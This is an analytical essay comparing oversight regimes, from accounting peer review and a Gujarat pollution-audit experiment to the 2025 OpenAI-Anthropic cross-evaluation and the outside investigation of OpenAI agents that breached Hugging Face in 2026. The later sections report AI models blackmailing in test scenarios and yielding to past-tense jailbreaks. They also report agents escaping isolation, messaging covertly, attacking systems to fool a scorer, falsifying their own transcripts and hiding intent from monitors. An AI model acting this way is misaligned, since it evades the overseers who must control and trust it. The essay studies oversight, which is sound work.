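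The reviewers gave the firm a clean opinion if they found nothing significant. They listed weaknesses that were significant but not serious in an "unmodified" opinion. Serious weaknesses led to a "modified" opinion, and very serious ones to an "adverse" opinion. In one adverse opinion, the reviewers judged five of the six audits they examined to be substandard. The AICPA published each opinion without naming the clients whose audits had problems, and the firm had to write to the AICPA explaining how it would correct those problems.

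Of the 1,001 opinions, 453 were clean, 507 listed significant weaknesses, 34 were modified and seven were adverse. The reviewers found fault with more than half of the firms but called the problems serious at only 4%.

The AICPA funded the Public Oversight Board, which monitored the whole programme. *Auditing the auditors* (Lennox and Pittman, 2010) reports that the AICPA withdrew the money when the two disagreed over how much authority the board should have. In 2002, shortly before it dissolved, the board wrote that some people thought the AICPA and several of the largest firms had treated the board as a "shield" for the profession. It also reported that peer review had lost credibility because people saw it as "clubby" and not rigorous enough.

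### Deloitte's review of Arthur Andersen

In December 2001 Deloitte & Touche gave Arthur Andersen a clean review. Andersen audited Enron, the energy company that went bankrupt that month, and soon admitted shredding documents about that work.

The clean review doesn't prove that Deloitte was dishonest or even careless, although it looked absurd. Reviewers gave one opinion on a whole firm, and the largest firm in Hilary and Lennox's sample audited almost 3,000 listed companies. If a firm has 2,500 such clients and reviewers choose 100 of its audits at random, they have a 4% chance of opening any particular client's file. They have a good chance of noticing that a firm's audits are generally poor, but will usually miss a single disastrous one. A clean opinion on a firm of Andersen's size was therefore very weak evidence that its audit of Enron was sound.

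Few people outside the profession saw it that way. The Public Oversight Board described the "prevailing cynical view" of peer review as "You scratch my back, I'll scratch yours." In February 2002 a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, told a Senate committee that the process was "too incestuous." Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act that summer, after a second huge accounting scandal, at the telecommunications company WorldCom. The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), whose inspections replaced peer review for the auditors of listed companies. Peer review continued for audits of private companies.

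The PCAOB is formally a private body, but the SEC appoints its members and approves its budget and rules. Listed companies pay for it through a fee that depends on their stock market value. The PCAOB chooses the inspectors, who can't be current employees of audit firms. It inspects firms with at least 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones every three years.

These arrangements made the inspectors far more financially independent than peer reviewers had been, but the inspectors may have had less expertise. The PCAOB said its inspectors had worked in public accounting for an average of 12 years, while peer reviewers were partners and senior managers who were still doing audits. Palmrose, an accounting researcher whom Lennox and Pittman quote, called the exchange of expertise for perceived independence "a very significant trade-off". The new inspectors evidently saw some value in the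 old reviews, since they relied on them to decide which firms to examine in their first round.

### What clients learned from the reviews

Clients seem to have taken peer reviews into account, which suggests that the reviews had some value. Hilary and Lennox counted the listed companies that each firm gained and lost in the 12 months after its review. Firms with clean opinions increased their number of listed clients by 3.5% on average. Those with significant weaknesses stayed about level, and those with modified or adverse opinions lost 6.8%.

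These averages rest on small numbers, because half of the firms had at most one listed client and three quarters had no net change in clients. Still, 12 of the 41 firms with a modified or adverse opinion lost clients overall, and only two gained any. Among the 453 firms with clean opinions, 60 gained clients and 29 lost them.

Hilary and Lennox found no link between a firm's opinion and the clients it gained or lost in the year before the review, which suggests that clients were not acting on what they already knew about the firm. They also sorted the weaknesses, somewhat subjectively, by whether clients could have noticed them without the review, and found that only the hidden ones were associated with changes in clients. Firms with clean opinions were also less likely to have clients that the SEC had pursued over misleading accounts. Lennox and Pittman describe another study, which used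 records from a company that insured audit firms against claims and found that firms with poor reviews tended to overwork their staff and accept risky clients.

The reviewers could often recognise a weak firm and were willing to say so in public, which cynics had not expected. However, the evidence comes mostly from small firms. The median firm had 25 staff, and Hilary and Lennox excluded Andersen because its review appeared as the Enron scandal was unfolding. The test also depends on companies generally wanting a good auditor. A company with something to hide may prefer a bad one, but such companies were evidently not common enough to reverse the pattern.

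Reviewers also reported more problems when they competed with the firm they were reviewing. Hilary and Lennox treated two firms as competitors if both were national or if their offices were within 50 miles of each other, and found a similar but weaker result at 150 miles. Rivalry therefore seems to have made reviewers stricter, contrary to the idea that competitors would protect one another. A local rival has a reason to find fault because it might gain the clients who leave.

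Hilary and Lennox worried that clean opinions from non-competitors had misled some clients. That is plausible, but the data can't show whether non-competitors were too lenient or competitors too harsh. Firms also chose their reviewers, so those that picked a rival may have differed from those that didn't. Settling the question would have required sending both kinds of reviewer to the same firm.

Lennox and Pittman found clearer evidence that letting firms choose their reviewers was a problem. Firms were more likely to change reviewers after a modified or adverse opinion, so reviewers who wanted to be invited back had a reason to be lenient. The nuclear plants that INPO reviews can't switch reviewers in this way.

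### What the public inspectors keep private

Clients apparently took no notice of public inspection reports. Lennox and Pittman studied 545 PCAOB reports, which described 731 weaknesses in particular audits, and found that the number of weaknesses in a firm's report didn't predict whether its share of clients would rise or fall.

Lennox and Pittman's explanation is that the PCAOB publishes less than the peer reviewers did. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, it keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls private if the firm deals with them within 12 months. It also gives no overall verdict comparable to "modified" or "adverse". They found that the parts of the old peer reviews that had influenced clients were mainly the quality-control criticisms and the verdicts.

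Peer reviews also became less useful to listed companies once reviewers concentrated on private audits. Many firms quit the programme after the PCAOB started its inspections, and those with the worst earlier reviews were the most likely to leave.

The year of privacy gives firms a strong reason to fix their faults quickly, but it also hides those faults from clients, who could put pressure on a bad firm by leaving. INPO's grades at least reach a plant's peers and its insurer.

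None of this shows that the inspectors did a worse job. Clients' choices reflect what people learned from the reports, and audits may have improved without any client noticing. Lennox and Pittman mention a study of 316 inspections of small firms in which 22 led a client to correct its published accounts. Another study they cite found that violations of accounting rules in PCAOB reports were associated with less reliable earnings figures, but found no significant link for peer reviews. Lukas Löhlein, who reviewed the research for an LSE blog, concluded that investors and audit committees, the directors who oversee a company's audit, don't seem to find either kind of report helpful. That is hard to reconcile with the client losses that Hilary and Lennox found. He also reported that almost half of small American audit firms left the market as a result of the inspections, which suggests the new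 system was expensive for them.

### The Gujarat experiment

Nobody assigned reviewers at random in American accounting, so researchers can't tell exactly how much the firms' freedom to choose their reviewers distorted the results. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), came much closer to answering that question. The state's pollution regulator approved the changes being tested and joined the study team, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*.

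Since 1996 Gujarat had required its more polluting plants to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured pollutants in the air and water, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. An audit firm couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could revoke a firm's licence for false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

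The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. The researchers randomly chose about half to come under new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
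- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also checked a sample of plants under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 93% of those plants met the limit for particles in the air, but the engineers found that 59% exceeded it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. The auditors seem to have written down an acceptable number without measuring. They did this even at some plants that were well below the limit, probably because making up a reading cost less than taking one.

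Across all the pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules reduced this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some firms audited plants under both sets of rules in the same year and reported more honestly under the new ones, so better auditors joining the experiment can't fully explain the difference.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits, mainly because they polluted water less. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants and shrinks to 0.11 if the highest 1% of readings are capped, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were real. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed.

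The dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions, probably because they had the most to fear from an honest audit. The regulator rarely threatened to close a plant or cut off its power for readings slightly above a limit, but did so in more than 70% of cases when a reading exceeded the limit tenfold. More truthful reports probably wouldn't have achieved much if the regulator had ignored them. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced a benefit of $7,300.

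The experiment tested the new rules as a package, so it can't show that paying auditors from a central fund would have worked by itself. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers didn't randomise its timing. They also doubt that the parts would work well alone, because an auditor could take a higher fee and still invent the readings if nobody checked, and a plant could still bribe an assigned auditor. The same caution applies to paying AI evaluators from a common fund, though AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* points out that current American proposals would typically let developers choose and pay their own evaluators.

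Gujarat's auditors also didn't compete with the plants they audited, so the experiment didn't directly test whether rivals judge each other fairly. And pollution is unusually easy to check, because a second engineer can sample the same chimney ten days later. A peer reviewer's opinion that a plant's managers have become complacent is much harder to verify. A joint body could send a second team that hadn't seen the first team's findings and compare the two, but some disagreement would be honest, so cutting a reviewer's pay for it would be risky.

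### Reviewers who later join the firms they judge

A reviewer can also be tempted to favor a possible future employer. Credit analysts, who judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, often leave rating agencies to work for companies they have rated. *Revolving doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) compared these analysts' ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same companies.

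Cornaggia and colleagues found that analysts at rating agencies inflated their ratings of future employers before they moved, but found no evidence that they inflated their ratings of other companies. They inferred this from gaps between agencies' ratings. Suppose an analyst normally rates a company the same as another agency does, but in the year before she joins the company, her rating rises by one step and the other agency's doesn't change. If the company's finances had improved, the other agency should have noticed too, so the gap suggests that she has become more generous.

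The departing analysts' inflated ratings became less informative when compared with market measures of the companies' credit quality. This is evidence against the innocent explanation that an analyst may rate a company highly and want to work there because she thinks well of it. If that were the reason, her high rating should have been a good guide to the company's finances.

The study can't show what an analyst was thinking, or whether the company had offered her a job before she raised its rating. It also identifies only analysts who moved. Others may have flattered a company and never received an offer, in which case the problem is more common than the study suggests.

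The prospect of a better job can also make people more careful. In *The job rating game*, Kempf (2020) followed the careers of analysts who rated securities backed by pools of loans, such as mortgages. The investment banks that arranged these securities were more likely to hire accurate analysts, and analysts became more accurate when their chances of being hired rose. In an earlier version of the paper covering 229 analysts, Kempf (2016) found that those who left for banks were more accurate than their colleagues, except when they rated securities arranged by their future employers.

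The two sets of results are largely consistent. An analyst who wants a job at any bank gains from a reputation for good judgement, while one who wants a job at a particular bank gains from pleasing it. Banning reviewers from ever joining the industry would remove both incentives, but would probably discourage good people from becoming reviewers. A narrower rule could require reviewers to withdraw from any case involving a company with which they are discussing a job. This would address the temptation that both researchers found, but would miss reviewers who hope for an offer and haven't started talking to the company.

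Peer reviewers already work in the industry, so the companies they inspect are natural places for them to seek their next job. They may also have less to gain from accuracy than credit analysts do. An analyst's ratings are public, and anyone can later check whether the borrower repaid, so an analyst who is hard on one company can impress others. INPO's reports on nuclear plants are confidential, so the employer most likely to read a reviewer's criticism is the one being criticised.

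## OpenAI and Anthropic testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their in-house safety tests on each other's models. This was the first major cross-lab safety evaluation, and both companies published their results on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests, and a parallel report (OpenAI, 2025) describes OpenAI's.

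Anthropic tested two general-purpose OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company also ran its tests on its own models for comparison. The results don't cover either company's current models, since both had released newer ones by the time they published and have since replaced those too.

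The companies tested only released models, through the public API (application programming interface) that outside developers use to build products. Each company relaxed some of the safety filters outside its models because they would have interfered with the tests. The results therefore describe the models themselves, and the public versions of ChatGPT and Claude might have behaved better. OpenAI could read Claude's reasoning and published extracts from it, but Anthropic couldn't use tests that depended on reading a model's private reasoning.

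### What Anthropic found

Anthropic relied mainly on an automated auditor, a version of Claude Opus 4 without the usual training to refuse harmful requests. Starting from 250 short instructions, the auditor invented scenarios and played the user. Another copy of Claude scored the conversations, usually without being told which model had taken part. The misuse scores, for example, are averages over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns.

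GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were the most willing to help with misuse. When standing instructions encouraged them to comply, they helped simulated users shop for nuclear materials, make bombs and plan terrorist attacks. A simple request was usually enough. In a milder case, a simulated financial adviser asked for a portfolio for a cautious 68-year-old widow, and GPT-4.1 proposed risky investments that would have roughly tripled her fees. Opus 4 did many of the same things but took more persuading. Sonnet 4 and o3 were more cautious. o3's caution had a small drawback, because it clearly refused harmless requests in about 4% of these extreme scenarios, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4.

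Every model except o3 had some trouble with sycophancy, which means flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. All of them sometimes encouraged simulated users who seemed delusional, and Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 did so most often. They usually began by suggesting that the user seek help, then gave in after a few exchanges. When instructed to emphasise empathy, even o3 went along with a cancer patient who believed that an oncologist was poisoning them as part of a growing conspiracy.

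Anthropic also used fictional scenarios that gave a model a chance to blackmail someone. o3 blackmailed someone in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%. Anthropic had to modify the scenarios for these two models, so their figures can't be compared with the other models' figures. Bowman and colleagues treat the results as proof that the behaviour can happen, and warn against using them to rank the models.

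In another test, a model had to complete an ordinary task and a harmful one without a second AI model detecting the harmful one. The Claude models succeeded much more often than OpenAI's, so Anthropic reported that its own models posed the greater risk here. It attributed most of the difference to test software that didn't preserve a model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next, which probably put o3 and o4-mini at a disadvantage.

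### What OpenAI found

OpenAI asked factual questions without letting the models search the web, and the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of them. On questions about real people, the Claude models gave very few false answers, mostly because they answered few of them. o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers, but also more false ones.

On a second set of short questions, the ratio of right to wrong answers was about the same for o3 and the two Claude models. If two models are each right half the time when they answer, one that answers 30 of 100 questions gives 15 right answers and 15 wrong ones, while one that answers all 100 gives 50 of each. The second model is more useful to people who can check its answers, but more dangerous for everyone else.

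The Claude models were good at following their deployer's instructions when a user tried to override them, and did slightly better than o3. Both Claude models and o3 got perfect scores on a test of guarding a password. But in a related example, Opus 4 recognised that a user was trying to trick it, decided not to reveal the password, and then repeated it while explaining its decision.

OpenAI also tested jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing a request to get around a model's safety training. It disguised each of 60 forbidden questions in about 20 ways, for example by translating it. Claude was most vulnerable to questions in the past tense. Both Claude models answered when OpenAI asked which tactics for promoting racism had been most effective in the past, while o3 and o4-mini resisted. The same trick got o4-mini to explain how restaurants had faked their hygiene records.

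The automated grader gave the Claude models slightly lower scores than o3 and o4-mini on this test. OpenAI's researchers read many of the responses marked as failures and concluded that most of the gap came from mistakes by the grader. For instance, when asked how a landlord could disguise discrimination against disabled tenants, Opus 4 listed lawful ways to choose tenants and included a reminder to apply them equally. The grader marked this as a failure, apparently because Opus 4 hadn't bluntly refused.

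The last set of tests looked for scheming, such as breaking a promise to a supervisor or lying about unfinished work. OpenAI had designed 13 scenarios with Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and ran each one 100 times per model. Sonnet 4 and o3 schemed least overall, while o4-mini and Opus 4 with reasoning on did poorly. OpenAI found almost no difference between the two companies' models on average, although according to a 2026 article in Mint, an Indian newspaper, the exercise found that Anthropic's models were more likely to deceive testers by denying that they had broken rules. Some extracts from Opus 4 fit that description.

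### Whether the rivals found anything new

OpenAI noticed that Opus 4's written reasoning often avoided words associated with lying, even when the model was about to mislead someone. When o3 was about to lie, its reasoning typically stated this openly, so a monitor could catch it. In one scenario, Opus 4 had used a loophole to exceed its computing allowance, and when the tester confronted it, it planned an explanation that would avoid admitting this. Such cases could be important for safety because a monitor that searches the reasoning for open talk of deception could miss them.

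This fault is the one a rival is most likely to have spotted first, but OpenAI didn't say whether Anthropic already knew about it. Bowman and colleagues say that Anthropic learned about limitations of its own models from OpenAI's results, but they don't say which limitations. OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched problems it was already working on, though it valued some tests in areas it hadn't prioritised, such as whether a model would report wrongdoing to outsiders.

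So it's unclear whether OpenAI already knew, for example, that GPT-4.1 would explain how to turn anthrax into a weapon, or learned this from a competitor. The companies could have settled such questions by listing their own models' known faults before they exchanged results. Comparing those lists with the results would have shown how much a rival's testing adds to a developer's own, which is the main thing to know before repeating the exercise.

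### How far to trust the results

Both companies mostly used tests they had built for their own models, which can distort the comparison in either direction. A developer designs tests around the faults it has seen in its own models, so a rival's model with different faults may pass. For the test of conflicting instructions, OpenAI gave Claude prompts that people working for OpenAI had found by attacking particular models, so Claude's good score is less impressive than it looks. OpenAI had also developed nearly all its scheming scenarios against its own smaller reasoning models.

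Anthropic had built much of its test software for Claude, and the software made OpenAI's models use tools in an unfamiliar way. GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with tools in about 6% of conversations, most often by claiming to use a tool without doing so. Anthropic couldn't test o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because the software didn't support it.

The tester's views also influence what counts as a failure. OpenAI chose its 60 forbidden questions on subjects that its own policies prohibit, and a company with different policies might reasonably accept a historical answer about racist propaganda. Even two tools from the same company could give different results. In Anthropic's main audit, o3 looked safer than most of the other models. But when Anthropic told Claude Sonnet 4 simply to look for bad behaviour, and ran it 50 times on each model, o3 did no better than the Claude models.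 Both companies rightly warned readers against precise comparisons.

Another weakness is that the two companies evaluated each other, which the American accountants' association didn't allow accounting firms to do. OpenAI and Anthropic also showed each other their results before publication to avoid misunderstandings. Neither report mentions a right to block the other company's publication.

The two companies were polite about each other's models in their reports. Anthropic judged o3 and o4-mini to be at least as well aligned as its own models overall, and OpenAI corrected grading errors that had counted against Claude. Both judgements may be honest, but a tacit agreement to be kind could have produced similar ones. The main evidence against such an agreement is that each company also published embarrassing examples of what the other's models would do.

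Each developer then said, based on its own tests, that its newer models had improved, with OpenAI citing GPT-5 and Anthropic citing Claude Opus 4.1. In the nuclear industry, INPO's next evaluation team would have checked such claims.

### The dispute over access to Claude

Around the end of July 2025, after the tests but before either company had published its results, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's commercial access to Claude. Wired reported that Anthropic had accused OpenAI's technical staff of breaking its terms of service, which forbid customers from using Claude to build competing products. OpenAI replied that developers routinely evaluate one another's systems and that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API. Anthropic said it would keep giving OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

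Safety testing was therefore exempt, at least in principle. But Anthropic could decide what counted as safety testing, and the boundary is unclear. A researcher who tests whether Claude can sabotage software also learns how well it writes software. An evaluator whose access depends on the goodwill of the company under test isn't very independent, and a commercial rival is especially likely to lose that goodwill.

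### The draft agreement of 2026

A contract could make access more secure, and the two companies apparently discussed one. The Information reported the talks in September 2026 in *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*. Its account rests on one unnamed person with direct knowledge of the talks, according to AzerNEWS's *OpenAI said to have been nearing AI deal with Anthropic*. The legally binding agreement would have given each company API access to the other's commercial models, but not to unreleased ones, and neither would have kept the other's data.

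Other outlets disagreed about whether the talks were still going on. Mint wrote that the companies "are negotiating", as did Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*. The headline of a Chinese bulletin, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, puts the talks in the present, but its text puts them earlier in the year, which shows how the confusion could have arisen. A few days later, Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, quoted a statement that "the deal was abandoned for unknown reasons" from a podcast's summary of the news coverage.

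These articles seem to rely on the same original report, so they don't confirm one another. Most likely, the companies and their lawyers discussed a contract earlier in 2026, before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, and never signed it. The claim that they abandoned the deal is third-hand. A Taiwanese summary, 聯合新聞網's *Information：OpenAI與Anthropic擬相互壓力測試 找出模型潛在漏洞*, says it was unclear whether they had finalised it and that spokespeople for both companies gave no comment.

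Later statements on the record don't settle the matter. OpenAI's head of global policy, Chris Lehane, said in September that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks, according to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026). He gave no details. Lawyers have warned that such cooperation could break competition law. OpenAI later signed agreements with four outside evaluators, none of them a rival developer, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

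Ehsan suggests that the companies' lawyers might have objected because of the usual legal risk of written findings, and because a rival could use a model's answers to train a cheaper imitation. Elon Musk, who floated a similar scheme, said the liability "would be enormous" if a developer released a model despite a rival's warning. He may have seen this as an advantage, since it would make warnings hard to ignore.

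These objections are reasonable, but they apply less to the reported draft than to a broader deal. The draft covered only models already on sale, so a rival's warning would come too late to affect their release. Any customer could already collect those models' answers, and the ban on keeping data was presumably meant to stop a tester from training on them. But if the ban required a tester to delete answers quickly, nobody could recheck a disputed result. OpenAI discovered its grader's mistakes in 2025 by rereading Claude's answers.

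### Testing a model and reviewing a company

Testing a rival's model may reveal flaws in the model, but it won't reveal that the developer skips its own safety checks. INPO's teams inspect how nuclear plants are run. A similar review of an AI developer might examine how it isolates its test environments, who monitors its agents, and what happens when an employee objects to a release.

Neither the 2025 exercise nor the 2026 draft covered such questions. For example, a competitor using the API could not have examined the test environment from which OpenAI's models escaped before the Hugging Face breach. Cross-lab testing might have given a useful warning that a released model tended to ignore restrictions, but it could not have shown whether OpenAI's restrictions were strong enough to contain an unreleased model.

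One advantage of model testing is that outsiders can repeat a published test through the API, at least with the normal filters on, whereas they can't check a nuclear plant's confidential grade. Testing a model also reveals fewer secrets than visiting its developer. According to unnamed sources in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, developers worry that embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company, could take proprietary information to rivals.

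Two companies can also test each other's models without creating a joint body, which makes it easier to start but leaves nobody to choose the testers or follow up on their findings. When OpenAI and Anthropic did this in 2025, each company's own employees tested its competitor's models. They shared their findings with the developer and the public, but the developer had no stated obligation to act on them.

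The two companies drew different lessons about whether to do this more often. OpenAI found the tests fairly easy to run and wanted more standard software, which it thought government institutes in the United States and Britain could help with. Anthropic found coordination took a lot of work and expected such exercises to remain a small part of its safety testing. It saw more promise in publishing its tests so that other developers and outside evaluators could use them. Publication would spread good tests much further, but a developer could also train its models to pass a published test, and no rival would be checking whether it had.

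## The outside investigation of OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI let two outside research organisations study the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face. The company had been measuring how well its models could hack, using a set of exercises called ExploitGym, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. It started tens of thousands of agents, copies of a model that each work through a task on their own. The agents were supposed to stay isolated from the internet and from one another, but some got out, began leaving each other messages, and between 11 and 13 July broke into Hugging Face and copied some of its private data and code.

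Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its data. On 20 July OpenAI realised that its own agents were probably the intruders, and it told the public a day later.

### The invitation and its terms

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, to investigate. According to The Decoder, METR had been calling for AI companies to log such incidents and have the most serious ones investigated in depth, ideally by independent researchers.

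METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms of the investigation. The parties agreed on 29 July, and work began that evening. METR employees Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra and Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt went to OpenAI's premises, expecting to stay two days. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the records.

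The agreement covered seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July. Six concerned the models involved, their instructions, what they did, their reasoning, whether they hid anything and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether ExploitGym had contributed to the misbehaviour. That question was reasonable, although a "yes" would move some of the blame to the people who designed the test.

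The investigators agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned fixes. They also left out how the behaviour arose in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern. This limited them to studying the agents' behaviour, whereas an INPO team would mainly have examined the company's.

The period covered by the investigation also left out some of the agents' activity. They had been using unauthorised message boards since May, and they continued attacking OpenAI's own systems until 19 July.

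### Two days become six

On the first visit, OpenAI gave the investigators part of the message board and about 80 transcripts, which record an agent's reasoning and actions. They asked for more and got about 200 additional transcripts. They received the full message board late on the last day. In their draft, METR and Redwood warned that they couldn't draw confident conclusions because they didn't know how complete the records were.

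On 3 August the outside investigators proposed a broader set of records. OpenAI replied that assembling it would take a lot of extra time, and chose to let them continue with the records they already had and describe the gaps. It invited them back for 5 and 6 August.

During that visit, the investigators found a way to measure how much activity their transcripts were missing. They picked 100 messages at random, found that 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written those 15. At first they could find only three of the agents. OpenAI repeated the exercise with a larger sample and estimated that the investigators had roughly 30% of the relevant activity after two visits.

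OpenAI invited the outside investigators a third time, for 15 and 16 August, and gave them about 1,200 transcripts chosen by a simple search similar to one they had suggested. This time they could link 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent in their records. They estimated that their records now covered a bit over 90% of what the agents had done on the message board.

The investigators learned only on their third visit that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, which an earlier search for deception had missed. This was one of the report's most worrying results. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting the investigators back, but it could just as easily have stopped after the first two days.

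The three investigators couldn't question the model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had cut off access to it, even for its own researchers. They also had only six days to review more than 1,000 enormous transcripts, so they gave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes and was often biased toward the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had disguised a harmful change to Hugging Face's code with an innocent description, and GPT-5.6 Sol's summary didn't make the deception clear.

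METR said it couldn't rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to it. A competitor's model would have had less reason to protect the agents, but OpenAI might not have wanted to show a competitor its transcripts. The investigators also ran out of time. They couldn't read much of the analysis from three of the 12 searches they ran across all the transcripts.

### What the agents were after

METR and Redwood found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had been given tasks that couldn't be completed in the intended way. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the exercises, but they believed that an automatic scorer would check their method and fail them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. But OpenAI's version of the test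 didn't check their method, so they had nothing to gain from the attack.

The agents often recognised that they were acting outside their task. The investigators found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, but none in which an agent tried to do so.

OpenAI (2026) said in its first public statement, on 21 July, that the models broke in to obtain the test solutions. Its technical report of 26 August, published on the same day as METR's, gives much the same explanation. A third OpenAI account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), is closer to METR's. It still treats looking up solutions as a primary cause, but also says that many agents already had the right answer and kept going because they were worried about the scorer.

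The agents' motive affects what OpenAI should fix. Hiding the answers better could have prevented another attack if the agents had wanted the answers, but it wouldn't stop agents that already have the answers and are trying to cover up how they got them.

OpenAI and METR agree on most other points. Both found that an internal research model did most of the damage and that GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part, and both blame the impossible tasks. They differ on how many tasks were impossible. OpenAI counted 198 of 898 tasks (22%) that none of its models had ever solved, while METR cites an estimate of 30 to 40% by ExploitGym's designers. Both figures may be right, because OpenAI's scorer accepted a correct answer even if the agent hadn't used the intended method.

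The accounts of tampering are harder to reconcile. OpenAI wrote that none of the tampering attempts it observed had affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. METR found false entries in at least 96 of its roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about 7%. The entries it found were small, obvious experiments, but METR thought a scorer checking the agents' methods would probably have read the same kind of transcript. OpenAI may have meant different logs, or may not have counted harmless experiments.

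Someone should have settled this before publication. The investigators had sent OpenAI a revised draft a week earlier, but they didn't see OpenAI's report in advance, and the agreement didn't cover checking the report's claims. In October, METR argued that developers should treat the tools that record agents' actions as critical to security.

### What only OpenAI investigated

OpenAI itself provided the facts that were most embarrassing to it. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, responders to a security alert traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym test and found agents using an improvised message board, but on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the test. After an outage on 4 July, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal system. OpenAI rebuilt the system and restarted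 its hacking tests on 7 July, four days before the break-in at Hugging Face.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. It says the leaders handling the July outage didn't know about the message board or understand how much the agents were communicating.

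But the company's own responders had identified such a board a week before the outage. An INPO team would have pressed the managers on why the leaders didn't know, whereas METR and Redwood had agreed not to examine the company's response.

The investigators also did not test OpenAI's reassurances. The company says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It also says its models' tendency to attack computer systems can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with ChatGPT's normal setup and instructions. Both claims may be true, but they are predictions about safeguards that were not in use during the incident. OpenAI had CrowdStrike, a security company, check its key findings, but CrowdStrike was working for OpenAI's lawyers.

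In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) noted that OpenAI left out the exact instructions it gave the agents. METR and Redwood describe those instructions, saying that OpenAI told the agents to use only the intended method and warned them that they would fail if they used another. Forlini also found OpenAI's report less technical than the one Hugging Face published in July, which included lines of code and evidence from its own systems.

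### Redactions, edits and future invitations

The agreement let the investigators describe its terms and the general scope of their work. OpenAI could redact anything else that wasn't already public. According to METR, OpenAI said it made redactions to protect its intellectual property. It removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model, along with some figures and parts of the methodology. It also limited the public report to 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, though the private version had more than 100. METR paraphrased some of the others.

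OpenAI has good reason to keep these records private, because competitors could learn from them how it trains its models. But the agents probably picked up their habits in training, so the same details might help explain the incident.

The investigators' report begins by stating that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. This assurance gave the investigators one good protection, because if OpenAI had insisted on hiding something important, they could have left the assurance out without revealing the secret. Readers still have to trust the investigators' judgement of what was important.

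Besides influencing the redactions, OpenAI commented on several drafts, and METR and Redwood made corrections and changed the "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone" in response. They admit in a footnote that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their substantive conclusions.

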